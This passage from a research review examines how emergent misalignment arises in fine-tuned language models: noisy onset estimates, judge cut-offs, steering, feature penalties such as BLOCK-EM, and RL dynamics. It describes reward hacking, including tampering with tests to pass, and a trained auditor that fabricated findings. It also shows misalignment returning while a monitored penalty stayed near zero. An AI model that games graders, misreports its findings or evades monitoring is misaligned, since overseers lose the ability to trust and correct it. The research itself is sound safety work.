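A model can have moved well toward misalignment by its last safe step, because a moderate difference is not significant if the scores are noisy. Judging by the reported p-values, a difference of about 0.35 points was enough for significance in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, whose final difference was 2.29, needed about 1.7. If DeepSeek's difference had grown linearly from the first step, the model would still have counted as safe until about step 30, so a last safe step of 36 is weak evidence of a late onset. Picking the latest checkpoint that passes also makes the onset look later, since one lucky measurement late in the run is enough to move the last safe step.

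The differences between seeds are the most valuable part of these results for finding a coordinate. Two seeds share the model, the data and the schedule, so any difference in their outcomes, or in when they reach them, must come from something that varied by chance. At step 24, one Qwen3-235B run counted as misaligned and the other as safe. A good coordinate should distinguish the two runs before then.

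Noise could explain that gap. If Qwen3-235B's scores are about as noisy as those of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the standard error of the difference is around 0.17 points. A steady decline to the first seed's final difference of 1.02 takes about seven steps to cover 0.17 points, so two runs declining at the same rate could easily seem to cross the line 12 steps apart. Three models became misaligned on only one seed, but if the error is similar for both seeds, the difference between seeds isn't significant in any of the three.

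The two tests also place the onset at different steps. In the second run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the last safe step was step 3 for truthfulness, when the model had learned only 6% of the task, and step 36 for alignment. With the other seed, truthfulness held until step 20, by which time the model had learned the whole task. In Qwen3-235B's second run, alignment declined first and truthfulness declined 24 steps later. Each kind of behavior may have its own onset.

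Some checkpoints that pass the alignment test have already changed in ways it doesn't detect. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training early and gave the models hostile system prompts (standing instructions), for example to be evil. Under these prompts, 43–48% of the early-stopped Qwen3-235B's completions were misaligned, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the secure version. Early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to its secure version. Under the evil prompt, 45% of its completions were misaligned, compared with 36% for the secure version and 74% for the fully trained one. In Qwen3-235B, at least, the ordinary score seems to lag behind the change in the model, much as test accuracy lags behind the learning of the rule in grokking.

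All 12 models became misaligned after training on harmful medical advice, and their decline started early. The last safe step was between 1 and 4 for 11 of them, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe step. The early onset is partly because the advice overlaps with the test, which includes sentences about human safety. Still, a model that starts to decline within four steps has hardly been in a metastable state.

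### Turns in the adapter weights

An abrupt change in the weights could date the onset without a judge. Rao and colleagues describe earlier work in which Turner and colleagues trained a rank-one LoRA adapter and found a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime. Rao and colleagues looked for the same transition while training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Following Turner and colleagues, they measured how much the adapter's path bends at each step. If $v_t$ is an adapter vector at step $t$, the measure is

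$$r_t = \frac{(v_{t+5}-v_t)\cdot(v_{t-5}-v_t)}{\lVert v_{t+5}-v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t-5}-v_t\rVert}.$$

It is −1 on a straight path, 0 at a right-angled turn and +1 if the path doubles back.

In the rank-one adapter, this measure spiked near step 200 of the first harmful phase, but misalignment rose earlier, soon after harmful training began. The spike also didn't recur when Rao and colleagues trained the model on harmful data again. Instead, the measure rose and fell repeatedly in every phase, whether the data were harmful or safe. The evidence is weaker because they compare the rotation of the rank-one adapter with misalignment rates from a rank-32 adapter, but the two adapters behaved similarly, so the conclusion probably holds.

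A spike need not even mean that the path has turned. Suppose that over five steps the vector moves a distance $D$ in a steady direction and a distance $N$ at random. In many dimensions, the random parts are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the drift, so

$$r_t \approx -\frac{D^2}{D^2+N^2}.$$

With $D = N$, the measure is −0.5. If the steady pull then halves, perhaps because the model has fitted most of the data, the measure jumps to −0.2 although the drift still points the same way. A single odd batch could also cause the jump. The rank-32 adapter's gradient also jumped at about step 200, though Rao and colleagues consider that jump spurious. Both runs may have seen the data in the same order.

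### Cycles of harmful and safe training

Rao and colleagues also tested whether a model's training history affects how easily it changes. They trained the model on harmful advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on harmful advice again, for roughly 700 steps each. Other runs used the reverse order. At first, realignment looked remarkably fast. Misalignment dropped sharply after five steps, or 40 safe examples, and the model then stayed aligned through the second harmful phase, as if the safe data had made it hard to misalign again.

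However, the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the second harmful phase made the model misaligned again. They don't establish why length had such a strong effect. Because the speed of a behavior change may depend on superficial differences between datasets, it isn't reliable evidence that a barrier exists or that one doesn't.

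A barrier should produce hysteresis, as in Ersoy and Wiesner's linear networks, where what a network had learned at a given L2 penalty depended on its history. To test for hysteresis in a language model, researchers would need to gradually raise and lower a single setting, such as the share of harmful examples, and check whether misalignment appears and disappears at different values. Switching the whole dataset can't test for hysteresis because it replaces one loss with another.

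### Alignment and training loss

Zhang and colleagues studied what shapes emergent misalignment by training Qwen and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets and comparing how well the models fit the harmful data with how they behaved elsewhere. In most cases, harmlessness fell roughly linearly as the logarithm of the training loss fell, so each halving of the loss lowered harmlessness by about the same number of points. If a single run follows this relation and its loss falls smoothly, harmlessness also declines smoothly, with no distinct moment of onset.

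This could explain why misalignment seems to appear after the model has learned the task. A task score levels off once the model reliably writes insecure code, but the loss can keep falling, and alignment can fall with it. Results from GPT-4o fit this account. When Schreiber and Goldstein reduced its learning rate to 3% of the default, it kept 97.7% of its task performance, but its misalignment fell by 76.5%.

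Zhang and colleagues then looked for models that fit the harmful data equally well but stay better aligned. Finding some would suggest that training can fork. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, some of which decayed smoothly or with restarts while others rose and fell in cycles. Among pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better score, they recorded the largest gap in score. These are the gaps in harmlessness, on a scale of 0 to 100:

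| Number of test questions | General user questions | Questions about harm |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 4.1 | – |
| 320 | – | 2.1 |

With 24 questions, some runs looked far better than others that fitted the data less well. With 200 or more, the difference nearly vanished. Sampling error normally shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions, and the difference shrank even faster, so there is no sign of a real gap.

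For this model and dataset, the schedule apparently doesn't affect where training leads. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that they may not have found meaningfully different minima, and a fork might depend on the order of the data instead. A lower loss also doesn't always mean more misalignment. In Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA runs on insecure code, the models that fitted the data best were less misaligned than those with an intermediate fit.

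### How a fixed cut-off creates an onset

Suppose the cut-off is the usual 30 and a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 and an average that falls by one point per step.

| Step | Average score | Answers below 30 | Answers below 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 70 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 60 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 30 | 50 | 2% | 16% |
| 40 | 40 | 16% | 50% |
| 50 | 30 | 50% | 84% |

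The decline is perfectly steady, yet the share of answers scoring below 30 stays near zero for 30 steps and then rises to 50% over the next 20. A researcher who plotted only this share would see a long stable phase followed by a sudden change. If onset is defined as the point where the share reaches 6%, it occurs at about step 34. Raising the score cut-off from 30 to 40 moves the onset ten steps earlier.

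Real scores may not drift like this. If a model gives mostly good answers and a growing minority of terrible ones, the cut-off hardly matters. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied whether a further round of training reduces misalignment, and recalculated misalignment rates from 509,453 scored answers with cut-offs between 20 and 40. At every cut-off, more than 96% of its 75 runs showed the same direction of change, though the reduction was smaller among the worst answers. The choice of cut-off probably matters less for judging whether a model has changed than for judging when it changed.

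Judge models can also introduce jumps in the measured misalignment rate. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that one judge used only about ten different alignment scores. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored identical answers from a model fine-tuned on legal data. The misalignment rate was 42.0% if a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned and 26.9% if it didn't, so about 15% of the answers scored exactly 30. If those answers had been slightly worse and the judge had given them 20 instead, the 26.9% rate would have jumped by 15 points. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, removed this problem and gave a rate of 32.7% under either rule.

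The results also depend on which model judges the answers. On another set of answers, the rate Gupta and colleagues measured rose from 3.7% to 8.0% when they replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini as the judge. In Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison of judges, GPT-4.1-mini gave the lowest or highest possible score to 81% of completions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 39%. A gradual change would therefore look more sudden when scored by GPT-4.1-mini.

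### Too few questions

Small question sets make smooth changes look jagged. Nghiem and colleagues had only 72 answers per checkpoint, so when the measured rate is near their 6% line, the difference in rates between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A rate that rose steadily by one point per checkpoint would therefore appear to jump and fall back.

A small set of questions can also miss a change completely. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, using 3,202 test items. They express each increase as a share of the largest possible increase. After training on insecure code, the models' average misalignment rate on the standard eight questions was 0.00, but discrimination had increased by 0.18. After training on misaligned maths answers,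 the rate was again 0.00, but deception had increased by 0.31. They tested the models only after training. Missing such changes during training would make the onset look later than it was.

### A measure without a cut-off

Nadaf avoided cut-offs by comparing how likely a model is to give two fixed answers. For each question $q_i$ there is a misaligned answer $a_i^+$ and an aligned answer $a_i^-$ of similar length, and the margin over $n$ questions is

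$$M = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log p(a_i^+\mid q_i) - \log p(a_i^-\mid q_i)\big].$$

The margin can rise long before the model gives a misaligned answer. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code and measured the margin at six checkpoints up to step 375. The direction of the first training step predicted which groups of questions would move most, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. The movement it predicted was practically the same size at step 20 as at step 375, so this part of the change was over by step 20.

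The margin seems to rise early, with no late onset, but it may not be specific to misalignment. It also rose when Nadaf trained the model on the same code presented as teaching material. A judge found more misaligned answers after training on the teaching version (4.5–8.0%) than after training on ordinary insecure code (1.8–5.2%).

Averaging can also hide a sudden change. If each of 40 runs jumped at a different step, the average over the runs would rise gradually. Within a single run, the average over questions would also rise gradually if the answers flipped one at a time. To find out how sudden the change is, researchers would need to track a continuous score for individual questions in individual runs, at nearly every step.

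## Does blocking a candidate direction prevent misalignment?

A direction can track misalignment closely without influencing it. To test for influence, researchers can hold the direction fixed during training and see whether the model still becomes misaligned.

### What a block can show

Imagine an energy surface with state A in the west, state B in the east and a ridge between them. Two passes cross the ridge, a northern one $5kT$ above A and a southern one $8kT$ above it. If the passes are equally wide, the rate of crossing is

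$$k \propto e^{-5} + e^{-8},$$

and about 95% of crossings use the northern pass. A chemist could hold various things fixed:

- **A side group that swings round only after each crossing.** The molecule crosses as often as before, because the side group merely accompanies the change.
- **The west–east position.** The molecule can't cross by either pass.
- **The northern pass, by putting a wall across it.** Crossings become 21 times rarer.

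With the wall in place, the molecule still gets across by the southern pass, but it takes 21 times as long. In a short experiment, the wall would therefore seem to prevent the transition almost completely.

Fine-tuning may lower the loss steadily without crossing any barrier, but blocking one direction can still shift learning to another. Suppose two internal features, $a$ and $b$, both help a model fit harmful data, with loss $\tfrac12(1-a-0.2b)^2$. Starting from zero, gradient descent raises $a$ five times as fast as $b$, and $a$ ends up accounting for 96% of the fit. If a penalty holds $a$ at zero, the model eventually fits the data using $b$ alone, but 26 times more slowly. If $b$ also causes misalignment, the penalty only delays it.

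A block can also prevent misalignment without showing which direction matters. Freezing all the weights would do this, much as confining the gradient to 16 random directions prevented grokking. A convincing experiment therefore has to show that the model still learns its task and that blocking an arbitrary direction doesn't work as well.

A direction is a reaction coordinate only if training moves the model along it on the way to misalignment. This can be false even if steering a finished model along the direction changes its behavior and suppressing the direction during training reduces misalignment.

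### Steering finished models

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the relevant directions in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_k z_k d_k.$$

Each $d_k$ is a fixed direction, and $z_k$ measures how active that feature is. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features, which they narrowed down as follows:

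1. Run the original model and a misaligned one on 44 questions, and find the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most.
2. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations, $h \to h + \alpha d_k$, and see whether the model becomes misaligned.
3. Adjust $\alpha$ for each feature so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten features with the strongest effect.
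4. Subtract those directions in misaligned models and see whether the models recover.
5. Read the texts that activate each feature most.

The most effective feature responded to quotes from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm. The limit on incoherence guards against broken text, but it is a poor test of whether steering damages a model's knowledge or skills.

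Open models respond to steering as well. Drake and Eberstadt removed the misalignment direction from a Qwen2.5-32B model trained on bad medical advice, which cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a random direction had no such effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which made 40.7% of its answers misaligned. Steering the model toward honesty lowered that rate.

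The evidence that steering changes behavior is strong, but it doesn't single out one direction. Ten features worked in GPT-4o, and an honesty direction taken from an aligned model worked in Llama. The choice of direction still matters, since Li and colleagues made misalignment worse by removing a direction derived from another dataset.

A direction that can cause misalignment may also differ from the one a misaligned model relies on. Drake and Eberstadt built a second direction from the original chat model alone. Adding it to that model made 11.5% of answers misaligned, whereas adding their insecure-code direction at the same strength produced no misaligned answers out of 800. But removing the second direction from the medical-advice model didn't reduce its misalignment.

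### Steering during training

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Like Nghiem and colleagues' trait directions, a persona vector $v$ is a difference between two average activations. To prevent a bad trait, Chen and colleagues propose preventative steering, which pushes the model toward the trait during fine-tuning by adding $c\,v$ to the activations, then removes the added vector afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, with the vector added, the model doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data.

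Suppose that fitting the data requires a shift of $s$ along $v$. If steering supplies a shift of $c$ during training, the weights have to learn only $s-c$, which remains after the steering stops. With $c=s$, the model should end where it began along $v$. A negative $c$ pushes the model away from the trait during training, so the weights should learn a larger shift to compensate, and the finished model should have more of the trait than it would without steering.

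Drake and Eberstadt observed this reversal when they trained Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice while steering away from the misalignment direction. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion one, averaged over three seeds each. Steering along random directions of the same size caused no increase. They conclude that removing the direction can be counterproductive when the training data are openly harmful. The sign of the steering seems a simpler explanation for the increase, because Nadaf projected the direction out instead and reports that misalignment fell at two model sizes.

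Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared steering during training (preventative steering) with steering the finished model. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 new facts, which also made it hallucinate more. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%. Steering the finished model enough to bring hallucination back to its original level cut the accuracy to 37%, while preventative steering left it at 79%. Preventative steering also had almost no effect on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but steering the finished model lowered the score considerably. On harmless medical data, preventative steering pushed sycophancy and hallucination below their starting levels, as the calculation predicts for $s=0$.

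A later audit was less encouraging. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on data that teach either hallucination or sycophancy. Even their strongest steering removed only part of the trait. They steered at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all of them, which may explain some of the difference. MMLU changed by at most 2.1 points as they varied the strength, but the models' willingness to comply with harmful requests changed a great deal. These are the results for hallucination, with compliance measured on the HarmBench test:

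| Model | Hallucination with strongest steering | Compliance without steering | Compliance with strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector evidently affected refusals more than hallucination. That happened to make these models safer, but steering against sycophancy raised Llama's compliance from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, so small changes like this one could be noise. The large changes suggest that a direction named after one trait may control another.

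### Projecting directions out

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning. They find candidate directions with PCA or a sparse autoencoder, interpret them, and collect the unwanted ones as the perpendicular unit columns of a matrix $V$. Throughout fine-tuning they replace each activation $h$ with

$$h - VV^{\top}h,$$

and they test the model without this change. Later layers never receive the component along $V$, so the loss gives the model no reason to move that component either way. Projection therefore avoids the compensation that steering away produces.

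According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that, for the same reduction in misalignment, it preserves performance on the coding task better than their own method of stopping training early. But they point out that someone has to find and interpret the directions separately for each model.

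Nadaf's version doesn't require a misaligned model to start from. Nadaf ran the same answers through the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct after two system prompts, one presenting the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The main differences in activation define a small subspace. Projecting it out while training on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension left misalignment at 27.5%. With Nadaf's subspace projected out, misalignment didn't return during a second pass through the data.

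However, the model also stopped giving bad advice in the domain it was trained on, where the share of answers that followed the training data fell from 90% to zero. A model that never learns the harmful task has little to generalise from, so this result can't show that the subspace separates the narrow task from broad misalignment. The random subspace may also be too weak a control, because it probably contains much less of the model's normal activity.

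Nadaf also tried blocking the same subspace in the weight updates. This had no effect, with misalignment at 26.6% compared with 26.7% in an unblocked run. The equation for a single layer suggests why. If an earlier layer changes the input $x$ to a weight matrix $W$, the output changes by approximately

$$W\,\Delta x + \Delta W\,x.$$

Nadaf's constraint removes the part of $\Delta W\,x$ that lies in the subspace, but it doesn't stop the activations from changing along those directions, because the original weights can still move the output there through $W\,\Delta x$.

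Blocking other directions can also reduce misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) subtracted the average activation on the evaluation questions from the activations on training questions. This makes the model's activations on the two kinds of question less similar, and it reduced misalignment in most settings. The models also fitted the training data less well, with a final loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94. If misalignment follows the logarithm of the loss, as Zhang and colleagues found for other data, the poorer fit alone would account for roughly a quarter of the possible reduction.

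### Penalising features with BLOCK-EM

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised a short list of features instead of removing them. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a sparse autoencoder for layer 20 of its 32 layers. To choose the features, they first trained a misaligned copy on bad financial advice, then:

1. Found the 250 features whose activity rose most and the 250 whose activity fell most.
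2. Steered the original model toward each change and the misaligned copy away from it, and shortlisted the features that best induced and repaired misalignment.
3. Tested different steering strengths, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and kept the 20 most effective features.

They then trained a fresh copy of the original model with an extra penalty. Let $z_k$ be the activity of feature $k$ in the model being trained and $z_k^0$ its activity in the frozen original on the same text. The new loss is

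$$L + \lambda\,\Big\langle \sum_{k\in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^0 - z_k)^2 \Big\rangle.$$

$K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. The average is over the tokens of the training answers. The penalty is zero when the features do not change or move away from misalignment.

Without the penalty, one pass through the financial data made 40% of answers to 29 held-out questions misaligned. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$ the rate was 21%, and with $\lambda = 100{,}000$ it was 2.8%, although 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers above layer 20 gave a similar reduction without the extra incoherence.

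The same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad data. Averaged over six domains, with $\lambda = 13{,}000$, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers increased by 2.72 percentage points, and success at the trained task fell by only about 4%. This is impressive because the model still gave the bad advice it was trained to give.

In two useful controls, penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 features whose activity had changed most, chosen without the steering tests, reduced it only partly. Many features evidently change along with misalignment without contributing much to it. No single feature dominated, either. Misalignment fell sharply when the number of penalised features rose from 10 to 13, but penalising only the three added features had little effect.

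### Does misalignment return by another route?

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. With $\lambda = 3{,}000$, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes through the data. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the model became misaligned without moving the 20 features on the training answers. They considered three explanations.

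One possible explanation is that the features changed meaning during training. The autoencoder still reconstructed the model's activations well, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation. An autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately even if the model has started using some of the autoencoder's directions for something else.

Another possibility is that the layers after 20 had learned to produce misalignment by themselves. But misalignment also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers, so changes in them aren't necessary for it to return. They also replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 activations with the original model's for each token it generated. Misalignment dropped to zero, even though the later layers kept their new weights. This is strong evidence that those layers need a signal from layer 20 or below to produce misalignment.

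The remaining explanation is that the signal used other directions within layer 20. Replacing the whole activation vector can't show which directions matter, so Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the model in which misalignment had returned. They found 20 features that could still steer the model, with an average effect of 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original list. Penalising a combined list of 100 features kept misalignment lower during long training.

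Misalignment therefore most likely returned by another route through layer 20, but the last experiment doesn't prove this, because longer feature lists generally suppressed misalignment more in the single-pass runs, wherever the features came from. A fair control would use 100 features chosen without looking at the model in which misalignment had returned.

A fourth explanation, beyond their three, is also possible. The penalty applies only to training answers, so the original 20 features might have stayed still on those answers but become active again on the evaluation questions. Measuring those features on the evaluation questions would show whether this happened.

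According to Nadaf, Chen and colleagues had a similar failure in 2025 when they penalised movement along a persona vector and the model learned the trait through other directions. Nadaf's projection might have worked better because it removes a whole subspace at several layers, or just because the model no longer learned to give bad advice at all.

### Does training pass through these directions?

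Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. With 5% bad data, the toxic persona feature was already more active, while measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature therefore responds to a smaller share of bad data than behavior does. But each mixture produced a separate finished model, so these results don't show that the feature changes before behavior does within a training run.

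Nadaf didn't measure how the model moved through the subspace between the first training step and the end of training either. The first step on insecure code pushes the model toward misaligned answers, but relative to its size, the total weight change in finished misaligned models pushes that way only a fifth to a seventh as strongly.

Some runs also contradict the simplest version of the claim, that a model becomes misaligned if and only if it moves along the candidate direction. Drake and Eberstadt's fifth seed moved almost as far along the misalignment direction as the other seeds without becoming misaligned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's longer runs became misaligned while the penalised features stayed still on the training data. The two studies used different models and directions, but neither candidate behaves like a reaction coordinate for all the runs in its own study.

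Blocking a direction can also make it useless as a warning. A developer monitoring the *BLOCK-EM* penalty would have seen a value near zero while a third of the model's answers became misaligned.

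## What is known about how deception and reward seeking arise in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces its own training data, unlike in fine-tuning on fixed examples. The model answers a prompt, a grader (a program or another model) scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the model learns therefore depends partly on which answers it happens to try. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the reasoning of Qwen models before and after RL and found that, after RL, they used the strategies they already had in different proportions.

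A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to each prompt. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 answers in a group fail a coding task, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If one answer instead gets full marks by tampering with the tests, its advantage is 3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26. The update makes tampering more likely, so later batches tend to contain more of it, which further updates then reinforce.

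A model that tries a shortcut once in 100,000 answers has only a 12% chance of finding it in a run of 12,800 answers. It would try the same shortcut about 1,000 times in a run of over 100 million answers, the figure Lambert (2026) gives for Beam, a recent language model, in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*. But Lambert also describes RL across about a million environments, which are separate tasks with their own graders. If only one environment allows the shortcut and the model answers it 100 times, the model is again very unlikely to find it.

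Sampling can also make otherwise identical runs turn out differently. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small Qwen model 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. The reward was the model's own rating of its answer, from 0 to 9. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen. Afterwards, the models from different runs gave different identities, including Llama-3 and a guardian angel of China. The grader changed along with the model, which probably makes these runs more sensitive to chance than most. Still, keeping the data order the same doesn't guarantee the same outcome, so a restart experiment in RL has to resample the answers too.

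### Does a rewarded shortcut have a critical size?

A lucky start followed by rapid growth resembles nucleation, the process by which droplets form in a cooled vapour. Molecules lower their energy by joining a droplet, but the droplet's surface costs energy. For radius $r$, the total is

$$E(r) = 4\pi\gamma r^2 - \tfrac43\pi u r^3,$$

where $\gamma$ is the cost per unit of surface and $u$ is the gain per unit of volume. The energy peaks at $r^* = 2\gamma/u$. Smaller droplets usually evaporate and larger ones usually keep growing, so the radius is a rough reaction coordinate, with a committor near one half at $r^*$.

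A behavior's share of the model's answers might work the same way, but an equation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) implies otherwise. Suppose a share $p$ of answers shows the behavior, and these answers score $g$ standard deviations above the rest. Advantages average zero, so the behavior's average advantage is $g(1-p)$ and that of the other answers is $-gp$. Each kind of answer pushes the model in proportion to its share times its advantage, which gives $gp(1-p)$ for the behavior and $-gp(1-p)$ for the rest. The log-odds $L = \ln[p/(1-p)]$ then change at the rate

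$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, p(1-p),$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. If $g$ is positive, the behavior grows from any share above zero. Nothing corresponds to the surface cost that makes small droplets evaporate.

Growth from a small share is very slow, however, because a rare behavior contributes to few updates. Solving the equation with constant $g$ gives these times, in units of $1/(2\kappa\eta g)$:

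| Starting share | Time to reach 1% | Time to reach 10% | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 905 | 1,000 | 1,013 |
| 1% | – | 95 | 108 |
| 10% | – | – | 13 |

A behavior that starts at 0.1% stays below 10% for about 99% of the time it needs to take over. On a plot, the late rise would look like an escape from a metastable state, although there was no barrier to cross.

A threshold can still appear if the shortcut's reward advantage runs out as the model learns to do the task properly. Suppose the remaining advantage, added up over the rest of training, is 500 of the table's units. A shortcut that starts at 0.1% then ends at 0.2%, while one that starts at 0.4% ends at 99.6%. The dividing line is at about 0.2%. A shortcut below the line stops growing but doesn't disappear as a small droplet would. The line also moves during training as the remaining advantage runs out, so a coordinate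 for this model would have to combine the current share with the remaining advantage.

The evidence for the equation is encouraging but indirect. Beam's developers, at the company Reflection, fitted $\kappa\eta$ to one run and used a companion equation for reward to predict how much each component of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor. The equation for behaviors correctly predicted whether misbehaviors would grow or shrink under different reward functions, but the developers' examples are matters of style, such as unnecessary formatting.

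They also estimate $p$ and $g$ from a few dozen groups of answers before RL begins. In 40 groups of 16 answers, a behavior that makes up 0.1% of answers would appear less than once on average, so the forecast would usually miss a shortcut that rare.

### Why varied training may favour reward seeking

A reward-seeking model works out what the grader wants and acts on it. This strategy could work in many environments, whereas a trick for one coding task may be useless in the next. *Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy model. In each environment, the expected reward is

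$$R = p\,x + (1-p)\,y,$$

where $p$ is the probability of a reward-seeking answer, $x$ is the average reward for such answers and $y$ is the average reward for the others. Both kinds of answer improve with practice and can eventually earn full reward. If reward seeking starts with a higher average reward and carries over between environments, while other skills mostly don't, it wins once there are enough environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments it needs, and the relationship is nearly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

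The threshold calculation above suggests why. If the same number of answers is spread over ten environments instead of one, each local skill gets a tenth of the practice, so reward seeking, which is practiced in every environment, keeps its lead about ten times as long. The starting share that reward seeking needs falls from about 0.2% to 0.02%.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the framework on different RL pipelines and models. They argue that such measurements give researchers a shared basis for testing arguments about how traits spread, which are still mostly qualitative.

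*Physics of RL* acknowledges that its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task doesn't make the reward-seeking version of the model any better at it. A reader of the post also pointed out that reward seeking isn't the only strategy that transfers, since arithmetic does too. If varied training strengthens general honest skills as quickly as it strengthens reward seeking, reward seeking loses its advantage.

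### Traits that spread without earning reward

A trait can become more common just because it tends to occur in well-rewarded answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be the amount of the trait in an answer, $T$ its average over all answers, and $\omega$ the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. Then

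$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \langle \omega\,\Delta s \rangle.$$

The first term is selection. If 10% of answers flatter the user and a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely on average, flattery rises to 12%, and the covariance is 0.02. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the score of the same answer. It is zero for traits visible in the text, since a flattering answer stays flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. It may not be zero when the score comes from an activation direction, because the model can start to represent the trait differently.

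Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer, rewarding only correctness. They varied how often the suggestion was right and measured how much a wrong suggestion influenced the model. The selection term closely matched the measured changes in this influence. The equation follows from the definitions and can't be false, so the match shows only that a sample of answers is enough to estimate the selection term. Computing $\omega$ also requires the checkpoint after the step, so the equation explains a change that has already happened, whereas Beam's equation is meant to forecast one.

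### From reward hacking to reward seeking

Models often earn reward in ways their designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Beam's developers first used a judge that inferred the model's confidence from its wording, and the model learned to exploit this. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. Under their first reward schemes, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

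*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those in training. In the paper's account, the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task, and inoculation prompting partly prevents the spread by reducing the mismatch between what the developers intend and what the grader rewards. If so, the spread depends partly on whether the hack conflicts with what the developers intend.

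The order of events matters for a coordinate. The hacking rate could serve as a warning if broad misalignment regularly follows hacking after a delay, but it would only be another order parameter if both rise at the same step. Højmark and colleagues' result for hacking doesn't show whether there is a delay, because it compares finished models. When they changed what gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, believed about its grader, its behavior shifted toward what the grader favored by an average of 33 percentage points. The shift was 86 points in a version trained to hack.

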